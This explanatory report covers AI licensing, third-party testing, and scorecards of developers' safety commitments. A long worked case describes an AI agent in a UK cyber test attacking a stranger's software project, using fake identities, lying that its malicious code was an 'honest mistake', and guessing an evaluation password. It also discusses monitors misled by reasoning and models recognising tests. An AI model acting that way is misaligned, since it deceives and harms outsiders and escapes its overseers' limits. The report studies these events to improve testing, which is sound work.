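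On 12 June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which govern what American companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The October 2026 Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argues that these interventions amount to a licensing system in practice.

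The argument is persuasive up to a point. A licence is permission that the government can withhold, and a developer that has watched a rival lose its best models for more than two weeks will want permission whether or not the law requires it. Even a voluntary request from an agency with that power is hard to refuse. But an ordinary licensing system has published criteria, a timetable and a way to appeal, so a nuclear operator, for example, knows what it must prove to get a licence. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders could not tell what a model had to do to pass.

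The federal order is less detailed than the EU Code but has more force, which is unusual. The Code explains at length how to evaluate a model, but the Commission has only just gained the power to fine anyone under the Act behind it. The order has no penalty of its own and little public detail, yet the government that issued it has already taken two frontier models off the market. In a sense, the state can now stop a release, as some researchers wanted. They also asked for evidence, stated thresholds and independent review, because without these a company can't tell whether making its model safer would get it released.

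### Outside testing, from survey to statute

Most of these texts include the advice to let outsiders test a model. The California bill that Newsom vetoed stated this advice most firmly, and the pledge that six companies are now carrying out still sets no deadline for such testing.

| Text | What it provides on outside testing | What happens if a company does not do it |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI survey (2023) | 98% of respondents support outside audits | Nothing |
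| White House commitments (2023) | Companies promise outside testing before release | Bad publicity |
| NIST framework (2023) | Independent assessors, or internal experts who did not work directly on the system | Nothing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | An outside auditor can certify the management system, without testing the model | No certificate |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Companies consider outside results "as appropriate" | Bad publicity |
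| SB 1047 (2024) | Mandatory third-party audits | Nothing, because Newsom vetoed it |
| California Report (2025) | Third-party assessment, with legal protection for researchers | Nothing |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Outside evaluation, unless the model is comparably safe or no evaluator can be found | Possible fine or order under the AI Act |
| SB 53 (2025) | Large developers describe how they use third parties | Up to $1 million for failing to publish this or to follow their own framework |
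| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Disclosure on California's model | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeated violations |
| Federal executive order (June 2026) | Voluntary government access up to 30 days before release | No penalty in the order, but the government has used export controls |
| Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Companies hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing | No stated penalty |
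| Paris Call (November 2026) | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | No stated penalty |

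## A worked case: an AI agent that acted outside its test

Outside tests are meant to find dangers before they reach the public, but they can also create them. In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well AI agents could break into a simulated network when one of them, running on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, attacked a real software project to try to find a way in. AISI and Anthropic have both published a good deal about the incident, so the recommendations can be checked against a real case.

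### The test and the attack

UK AISI wanted to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It made 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data. As AISI's *Incident Report* explains, the testers deliberately gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and because a human attacker would have it. The testers also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. They did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

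In the most serious run, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods. When those failed, it concluded that the target network was getting software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and picked a project there whose developer had no connection to the test. It submitted a change containing malicious code and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving it. After another developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake" and appeared to fix it while trying to put the malicious code back. The maintainer never approved the change.

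AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

This activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Within an hour, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

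AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says some of the actions had a limited real-world effect and admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. The finding on harm is fairly narrow, since an agent lied to strangers and used up their time. AISI stresses that the public does not get models in this configuration. That is less reassuring for Mythos 5 than for most models, because iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that invited customers also receive it without the classifiers built into the related public model, Fable 5.

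An error by AISI is part of the explanation. In some runs, the instructions prohibited the intended route to the data, so the agent had no permitted way to succeed. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with these instructions. But agents also acted against outsiders in some runs with correct instructions.

### The replays and Anthropic's assessment

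AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI replayed the attack in a simulation with no internet connection. When the record of an agent's work gets too long, the agent condenses it into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona", which the model had used for real people. They added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. In some replays they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it about the maintainer.

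With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in all 25 samples, even with all 16 clarifications. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.) When they added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

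Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. When asked about this directly, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, though many human programmers have such files. In 17%, it argued that a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. All the invalid arguments the researchers identified supported the conclusion that let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks even when they reasoned badly, though they say their evidence for this cause is indirect.

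The researchers also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios to find out how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's later models in 1% or fewer. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed to the later models' lower rates, while AISI can't rule out that these models recognised a test of their alignment and behaved accordingly. The later models raised the possibility of a test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs.

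Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs in which Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions "impacted real people and organizations". Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). XenoSpectrum reports that in six of the eight less serious runs, the model repeatedly tried to guess the password of the evaluation computer. AISI had written in August that no agent tried to attack its systems. Both statements could be true if that computer was inside the sandbox, but readers of the August report would not have expected the guessing.

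### Five questions to ask about an incident

An investigator can use five questions to compare an incident like this with the guidance:

1. Which category of risk does it fall under?
2. Which design measure addresses it?
3. Which test result should have stopped or restricted the run?
4. Who owned the decision, at the developer and at the testing body?
5. What did anyone have to report, to whom, and under which rule?

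Each answer should name the recommendation that applies, say whether the organisation was following it, and identify the evidence that would prove that. Neither AISI nor Anthropic analysed the case this way, so the judgements about compliance are inferences from what they published. Two of the most relevant documents, AISI's post on best practice and the US agencies' advice on incidents, came out in October, so it would be unfair to fault anyone for not following them in July.

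### The category of risk

The two most likely categories are misalignment and a mistake, which differ in whether the system knows that it is causing harm. In August AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The replays favour misalignment, because the clarifications should have stopped Mythos 5 if it had simply been mistaken about the maintainer. Better information alone did not stop the attacks, so it makes little difference to the remedy even if a model that has persuaded itself that its target is simulated does not "know" it is doing harm.

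AISI had designed the test to study misuse, by measuring how much a model could help a human attacker. It did not anticipate that an agent would use the internet against real people on its own initiative. Mylius's advice to look for hazards systematically applies here, and AISI had followed it only in part. It had weighed the risks of internet access for earlier models but missed this risk. To show compliance, it would need a list of hazards, dated before the test, that included harm to people outside the test. Mylius's own example was an agent that sends sensitive data to outsiders, so an analyst using that method would have had a good chance of asking what else an agent might send them.

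### The design measure

Shah and colleagues recommend treating a model as an untrusted insider, with limited permissions, a sandbox and monitoring. AISI had a sandbox, and no agent escaped from it. The sandbox protected AISI's other systems, but the open internet connection left everyone else exposed. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the agents it had asked to hack something had the loosest network limits. If they mainly needed the internet to download tools, a list of approved sites would probably have been enough.

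Telling the agent to leave outsiders alone would have taken almost no effort. In the replays, the model attacked in all 25 samples without an instruction not to attack, and in 3 of 25 with one. That is a large improvement, but not enough to rely on. With so few samples, the true attack rate with the instruction could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The researchers put the instruction in the agent's summary, and putting it in the original task might work better.

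An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In a separate incident during one of Anthropic's own evaluations, the company's monitor would probably have missed the attack because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor could instead check what the agent does, for example whether it is opening an account on an outside website. To show that such controls work, AISI could keep the log of a rehearsal in which an agent tries to reach a forbidden site, the network blocks it and the monitor raises an alert.

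Anthropic was responsible for training Mythos 5 to respect the limits of its task. Its alignment training clearly wasn't good enough. The best evidence of an improvement would be a low rate of attacks in tests that a model does not recognise as tests of its alignment. Later Claude models have shown a low rate, but it has not yet been shown that they didn't recognise the tests.

### The result that should have restricted the run

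The conditional rule for dangerous capabilities applies here, but UK AISI's published account describes no threshold for internet access. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Anthropic's own framework would not have supplied a threshold either, since it had dropped cyber operations from its list of dangers in February.

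There had been several warnings. On 21 July, four days before the agents began acting against outsiders, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed a security incident that AISI later compared with its own. Earlier, an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw had published a personal attack on a maintainer who rejected its code, which Anthropic has described as a real-world warning sign. None of this showed that Mythos 5 would attack a stranger's project, but a model that cheats on a hacking test has already ignored one limit on how it may reach its goal, and that was reason enough to restrict its internet access before the next run.

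A rule for stopping runs early would also have helped. In their 100 scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues recorded how far each agent got, from investigating an outsider to delivering malicious code. They treat creating a fake identity as the first stage with effects outside the test, so a tester could end any run in which an agent tries to create one. Stopping early seems important because, according to XenoSpectrum's summary of the October findings, agents that had begun an attack almost never stopped. AISI could show that it complied by producing a written rule dated before the run and a record of the runs it had ended.

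### The owner of the decision

Control was divided between AISI, which decided to open the internet connection, and Anthropic, which had given AISI, as a trusted testing partner, the ability to switch off Anthropic's filters. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) held AISI responsible, writing that it had "accidentally attacked other companies". AISI accepts that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

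The three lines of defence used in banking would require a named person outside the testing team who could refuse permission for the run. AISI had something like this once its security team raised the alert. Within an hour, AISI had shut everything down and cut internal access to the most capable models. AISI's public account doesn't name anyone who had to approve internet access for Mythos 5 beforehand. The approval seems to have carried over from weaker models.

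*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on an earlier model, recommends "recurrent authorization", which would mean that permission expires unless someone renews it. AISI needed this recommendation more than any other. Compliance would be easy to prove with a signed approval that names the model, the network access and the date. Anthropic could have a matching document that sets conditions for any tester who switches off its filters.

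Anthropic also decides whether AISI sees a model. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. A tester that depends on developers' goodwill may find it hard to make demands of them, and a developer can appear to be avoiding scrutiny if it asks too much of its testers.

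In its October investigation, AISI was also investigating itself, in close contact with Anthropic. It is sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review, which is the right remedy. METR has a separate agreement with Anthropic to investigate incidents in Anthropic's own evaluations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that agreement initially runs for eight weeks and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

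### The duty to report

AISI published its first report on 4 August, a week after it discovered the attack. Before publishing, it told GitHub, helped notify the users the agent had contacted, and removed what the agent had left behind. It also contacted other affected parties. This was good practice, but AISI's report cites no law that required any of it.

California's SB 53 probably did not require anyone to report the attack. AISI isn't a developer, so the law's reporting duty doesn't cover it. Anthropic is a developer, but the attack seems to fall outside the law's narrow definition of an incident, since Mythos 5 deceived a stranger, not its developer, and nobody got hurt. Under the EU's AI Act, a failed attack may not count as a serious incident. The voluntary advice to share information about incidents does apply, and AISI followed it. Dated copies of the notices would be sufficient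 evidence of this.

A reporting rule should specify how organisations look for incidents as well as how quickly they must disclose them, because they cannot report incidents they have not noticed. After July, AISI searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews. Anthropic's experience suggests that such a search can easily miss incidents. It scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July, then found in August that it had missed a fourth, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

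### Advice for developers applies to testers too

Most of the recommendations that apply to this case address companies that build models. But a tester that runs a frontier model with internet access and no filters can do as much damage as the developer. Anthropic's four incidents support this, because all of them happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. In those incidents, the model had been told it had no internet access but a configuration error connected it, whereas AISI opened the connection on purpose. The advice on permissions, monitoring and approval would have helped in both cases, and the US agencies' October advice rightly covers organisations that test agents as well as those that train them.

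AISI had a serious reason for being permissive, because testers who restrict an agent too much may underestimate what a criminal could do with it. Simulation avoids the danger to outsiders but can make the results harder to interpret. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how AISI tested the model for unsanctioned attacks in full simulation before its release. In the 100 scenarios, Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it is hard to know how it would behave on a real network. A reasonable compromise would be to use simulation to learn whether a model would attack outsiders, and a real but tightly limited network to learn how well it can hack.

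In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), UK AISI now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Shah and colleagues set the same standard for developers by telling them to plan for a model whose training has failed.

### Recommendations that nobody could check

Some of the advice is too vague to tell whether AISI followed it. AISI could argue that the agents' task required internet access, and that its monitoring worked because it eventually caught the attack. More precise versions of the advice are not difficult to write.

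| Recommendation | Why it settles little about the July test | A version that an auditor could check (all figures invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Give an agent only the permissions its task requires | AISI believed that the task required internet access | The agent can reach only the sites on a list that staff approved before the run |
| Monitor the agent and step in when something looks wrong | AISI did step in, up to three days after the activity began | In rehearsals, the monitor stops an agent within five minutes of its first contact with an outsider |
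| Renew authorisation regularly | "Regularly" could mean every week or every two years | Internet permission expires after 90 days, or as soon as AISI tests a more capable model |
| Share information about incidents | There is no deadline and no list of recipients | The tester notifies everyone affected within 72 hours |

Some of AISI's own reforms have the same weakness. In August it promised to require staff to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. That is an improvement, but AISI didn't specify who would judge the justification or what would make it inadequate. Had this rule applied in July, a tester would have satisfied it by writing "the agent needs to download tools".

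## How far developers have followed the recommendations

As in the July case, much of the advice is too vague to check, which makes it hard to tell whether the whole industry follows it. Three groups have tried anyway, by breaking pledges and policies into small questions and scoring companies on each. Their results look hard to reconcile, with OpenAI getting 83% from one group, 33% from another and a C from the third.

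The groups measured different things. One looked for public evidence that companies had kept a pledge, another scored the written promises in companies' safety frameworks, and the third asked a panel of experts to grade companies' overall conduct. All three worked from outside the companies. The most useful source of evidence about what happens inside a company is METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting.

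### Public evidence on the 2023 pledge

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the Biden White House's eight commitments, seven at first and nine more over the following year. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They then searched for documents that each company had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for an indicator only if the documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

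The companies earned 256 of the 480 available points, or 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. Four of the indicators concern watermarks and similar labels for AI-made content, and companies that don't generate images or sound received those points automatically. Without these four indicators, the average falls to 47%.

Nearly all respondents to GovAI's survey supported outside testing, but only half of the 16 companies had published evidence that outsiders tested their models by attacking them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that their testers covered every danger listed in the commitment, including biological weapons and models that copy themselves. They were also the only two to earn the point for sharing private information with the government, because both had agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

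Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% in their abstract, with eleven companies at zero, but 23% in their results table, with ten at zero. The figures differ only because Palantir has zero in the abstract and full marks in the table. The 23% is probably right, because the overall average of 53.3% works out only with Palantir's full marks. On either count, most of the companies had published nothing to show that they kept their weights in a secure environment, limited which staff could reach them or watched for insiders who might steal them.

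A company may do something without publishing it, and only one of the eight commitments asked companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies that make public promises ought to show they have kept them, and could probably reveal more without harming themselves. This argument is only partly convincing for weight security, since a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. It is much more convincing for bug bounties, the rewards that companies offer to outsiders who report flaws, because a bounty works only if outsiders know about it. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on bug bounties too.

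The scoring was generous in other places, where the team gave a point for a constructive step even if the company was also doing something that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Two team members scored every item separately and disagreed on about a quarter of them before discussing their scores, largely because the commitments are vague.

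A high score also doesn't show that the pledge changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already working much as the pledge described.

### What the safety frameworks promise

Researchers can assess a company's written promises without knowing what it does in private. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject and 100% if its promise could hardly be better. Promises worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider".

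Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Six other companies, including Mistral, had promised to publish a framework but had not done so. The criteria follow the steps that Campos and colleagues proposed, from setting a risk tolerance to pausing, and the SaferAI team call them aspirational. The low scores mean that companies have written down little of what would be expected of a mature, dangerous industry, which is not very surprising in an industry this young.

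The scores on particular recommendations are more informative than the totals.

| Recommendation | Best score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| State a risk tolerance as a probability and a severity | 10% | None gives a probability |
| Have a process for finding unknown kinds of risk | 10% | None describes one |
| Have measures against loss of control | 30% (OpenAI) | Nine score 10% or less |
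| Appoint an executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | Eight score zero |
| Set up a risk committee of managers | 90% (G42) | Nine score zero |
| Have internal auditors check AI risk management | 50% (Microsoft) | Seven score zero |
| Let outside evaluators report without interference | 0% | All twelve score zero |

Some companies have partly defined their risk tolerance. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but it is unclear how likely such harm would have to be before OpenAI held a model back. For misuse, xAI's figure is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, also without a probability. xAI has no figure for loss of control. No company has published a figure comparable to the 1% a year in the earlier invented example. Without such a figure, outsiders can't tell whether a company's capability thresholds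 are in the right place.

Most frameworks cover two to four kinds of danger, such as biological weapons and hacking, and few explain why they leave out others. Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA hint that their testing might reveal new dangers, but none of the twelve companies describes a process for looking for them. This is a significant gap, given that UK AISI had not anticipated that an agent in a hacking test would attack a stranger's software project. Meta does say that it would design new tests for any new danger it found.

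Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or release models and receives anonymous staff reports of violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The SaferAI team could not tell whether this officer is one of the people who take risks or one of those who oversee the risk-taking.

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA, do not mention internal audit in their frameworks. All six signatories of the Joint Commitment scored 25% or less on this criterion. They have agreed to form internal teams by 31 December 2026, so those teams will be doing work that the companies' frameworks barely described.

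The SaferAI team also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best promise that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. On governance alone it would score 75%, against a median of 20%, so companies could improve a good deal by adopting each other's commitments. On analysing and evaluating risk it would score only 39%, perhaps because some of the necessary methods do not exist yet. These scores are probably a little too high, because they use the highest of twelve marks on every criterion and so are likely to include any mark that was too generous.

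A sceptic could object that SaferAI both wrote the criteria and scored companies against them. Siméon Campos, lead author of the framework behind the criteria, also co-wrote the assessment. SaferAI had also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The team disclosed this and published the reasoning and quotations behind all 780 scores, so a company can point to the specific scores it considers unfair. Many of the criteria also match practices that had broad support in GovAI's survey, and some resemble provisions of the EU Code of Practice.

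At least one finding is open to challenge. The team report that no company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. But METR's comparison of the same companies' frameworks quotes xAI's requirement that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, which looks like such a standard. Errors of this size would barely change a median of 18%, but they could easily change the order of companies a point or two apart.

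Anthropic's score also describes the May 2025 version of its policy, which is no longer in force.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the summer edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. They organised it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades.

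Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. (The report's text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but its score of 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 that a C+ requires.)

Companies scored worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. This category is the closest to the concerns of AGI risk research. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. The panel found that even the leaders had no explicit strategy, and that they scored higher because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another criticised the reliance on interpretability, arguing that detecting a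 problem inside a model does not prevent it.

Since the winter 2025 edition, Meta's overall grade has risen, those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen, and those of the other three companies in both editions have stayed the same. No company scored above a C+ in either edition. The changes may not mean much, because the institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use and appointed a new panel member. OpenAI's drop from a C+ to a C may reflect a very small difference in score.

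Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the panel's opinion. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. No company had run a trial on the model under review to measure how much it helps people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that external testers had finished testing a model only "after some period of broad internal use". AISI and others now want controls in place during internal use.

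The institute campaigns on AI policy, which gives companies a reason to distrust its grades. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could follow every recommendation on testing and auditing and still reject that ban.

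The Future of Life Institute has named experts do the grading and publishes the evidence they saw. But it chooses the experts, one of whom leads an advocacy group, and keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see whether one harsh grader lowered an average. The overall grades also cover subjects such as user privacy and military contracts, which have little to do with advice on AGI, so the domain grades better show how far developers have followed that advice.

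### The same companies on three scales

Only four companies appear in all three exercises.

| Company | Public evidence on the 2023 pledge | Written safety framework | Expert panel, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the last two columns) | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |

Companies score much higher on the pledge than on their frameworks partly because the pledge requires less. A company can earn the pledge's point for outside testing by showing that it has used outside testers. To score well on its framework, it must also commit in advance to how it will respond to the results and say who decides.

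Grading methods also make a large difference. For its domain on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence, but its own panel did the grading. The panel gave Anthropic a B− and OpenAI a C+, which sound far better than SaferAI's 34% and 33%, although some of the frameworks had changed in the meantime. Readers can therefore learn little from the absolute level of any of these scores. Both groups criticized the frameworks for weaknesses such as vague thresholds and a lack of independent audit, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

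The ranking of the companies is more consistent, with OpenAI and Anthropic ahead on every scale, but the order of Google DeepMind and Meta varies. SaferAI put Meta a point ahead because its framework has more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's more often uses phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The expert panel, which also considered published research and tests of the models, put Google DeepMind well ahead. Both judgements could be right, since a company can do more safety work than a rival while committing to less in its framework.

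### Inside Anthropic's risk reporting

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports three times in 2026. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues at length that the danger from misaligned models is low. Its eight claims together use all three kinds of argument found in safety cases. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (an inability argument) and very unlikely to have severe, general misalignment that it doesn't know about (an alignment argument). It also claims that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder or known problems (a control argument). If a model did have severe, general misalignment that nobody had noticed, Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

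Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. Shah and colleagues had warned in 2025 that this inability argument might soon stop applying. The reviewers had less trust in the alignment training and safeguards. They judged the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

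The METR team read an internal version of the report, including examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples made the team think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. In this case, the unpublished evidence counts against the objection that companies may do more than they publish.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal report, so they could judge Anthropic's reasoning but not test whether its monitors performed as described. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR changed some wording and improved its methodology in response to Anthropic's comments, but kept its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, and another company with a veto might use it.

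METR's other two reviews concern the risk from AI that automates research. In May, METR (2026) assessed the argument in Anthropic's February report about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR published an updated review alongside the original to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. These expected changes are modest evidence that outside review can improve a company's work.

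By November METR had much better access, including a private version of the August report and extensive other unpublished data. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR still agreed that the risk from July's models was low but, as in its other autumn review, it had reservations. It thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

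Anthropic has also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that goes through the 186-page report. It kept its risk rating for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests to measure.

These reviews concern a company that gave critics access and let them publish, so they don't represent the industry as a whole. A developer that admits no reviewers could be doing better or much worse.

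### Broken promises and breaches of law

Researchers have found at least one company failing to follow its own framework. xAI had committed to sharing its test results, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* records that the company released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. A draft of xAI's framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. xAI published the final version a month after the model's release, without those thresholds.

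The expert panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause. Although removing a threshold is not the same as breaking a promise, it has a similar effect on anyone who relied on it. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That effect on other companies is hard to test, since they had their own reasons to want more freedom.

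Researchers' judgement that a company broke its word is not an official finding that it broke the law. The case of the missing model card occurred several months before California's SB 53 took effect, so the Act's penalties for violating a framework did not apply. A low score is not evidence of a breach either, because a company that has promised very little could score 8% and still comply fully with the part of the Act that holds it to its own rules.

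The three scorecards are also too old to show how companies behave under the new laws. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence a year before SB 53 took effect, and the Future of Life Institute stopped two months before the European Commission gained the power to fine developers under the AI Act. SaferAI finished its assessment before Anthropic's February 2026 revision.

An official investigation could find problems that no scorecard would. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the misuse classifiers had a gap for eleven months before Anthropic noticed, and that the company then raised its earlier rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. For most of that time, a researcher reading Anthropic's policies would have given it credit for the safeguard. The European Commission could use its powers under the AI Act to look for such a gap without waiting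 for the company to find it.

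## Why recommendations are not adopted, and proposed remedies

A developer may leave a recommendation out of its rules because a rival is close behind, nobody knows how to carry it out, the danger is uncertain, there is no penalty for ignoring it, or the advice is bad. The right remedy depends on the reason. For example, funding research into better monitors won't help if a company already has a good monitor and switches it off to release a model sooner.

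### Competition

Naudé and Dimitri modelled the race to AGI as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research but only the winner gets the prize. Their 2020 article was one of the 16 that McLean and colleagues reviewed.

A simplified example with invented figures shows why such a race is expensive. Two equally able firms compete for a prize of 100, and whichever spends more wins. Neither can settle on a fixed budget, because a rival that expected it to spend 50 could spend 51 and win. In equilibrium, where neither firm can do better by changing its approach, each firm's spending is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, so it averages 50. A firm that spends 70, for example, wins 70% of the time, so it earns 70 on average and breaks even. Together the firms spend an average of 100, the full value of the prize.

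Now suppose second place pays 40. Coming first is then worth only 60 more than coming second, so each firm spends between 0 and 60, or 30 on average. Each firm's expected profit rises from 0 to 40.

In Naudé and Dimitri's own model, a second prize intensifies the race instead of calming it. Each team tries to maximise its chance of success without expecting a loss, and may fail to build an AGI even without a rival. Only the strongest team enters, unless several are tied. The second prize rewards a lesser AI that comes out of the same research, so a team that expects to win that prize can spend more without expecting a loss.

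In a simple example, the strongest team's chance of building an AGI is 0.4 × *x* / (10 + *x*), where *x* is its spending. With a prize of 100, the team breaks even when it spends 30, which gives it a 30% chance. If there is also a prize of 40 for the lesser AI, and the team's chance of winning it is 0.5 × *x* / (10 + *x*), the team breaks even when it spends 50, which raises its chance of building an AGI to 33%.

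| Reward (all figures invented) | Simplified contest: average spending per firm | Naudé and Dimitri's model: spending by the strongest team |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for first prize only | 50 | 30 |
| 100 for first prize, 40 for second | 30 | 50 |
| 100 for first prize, with a 50% tax | 25 | 10 |

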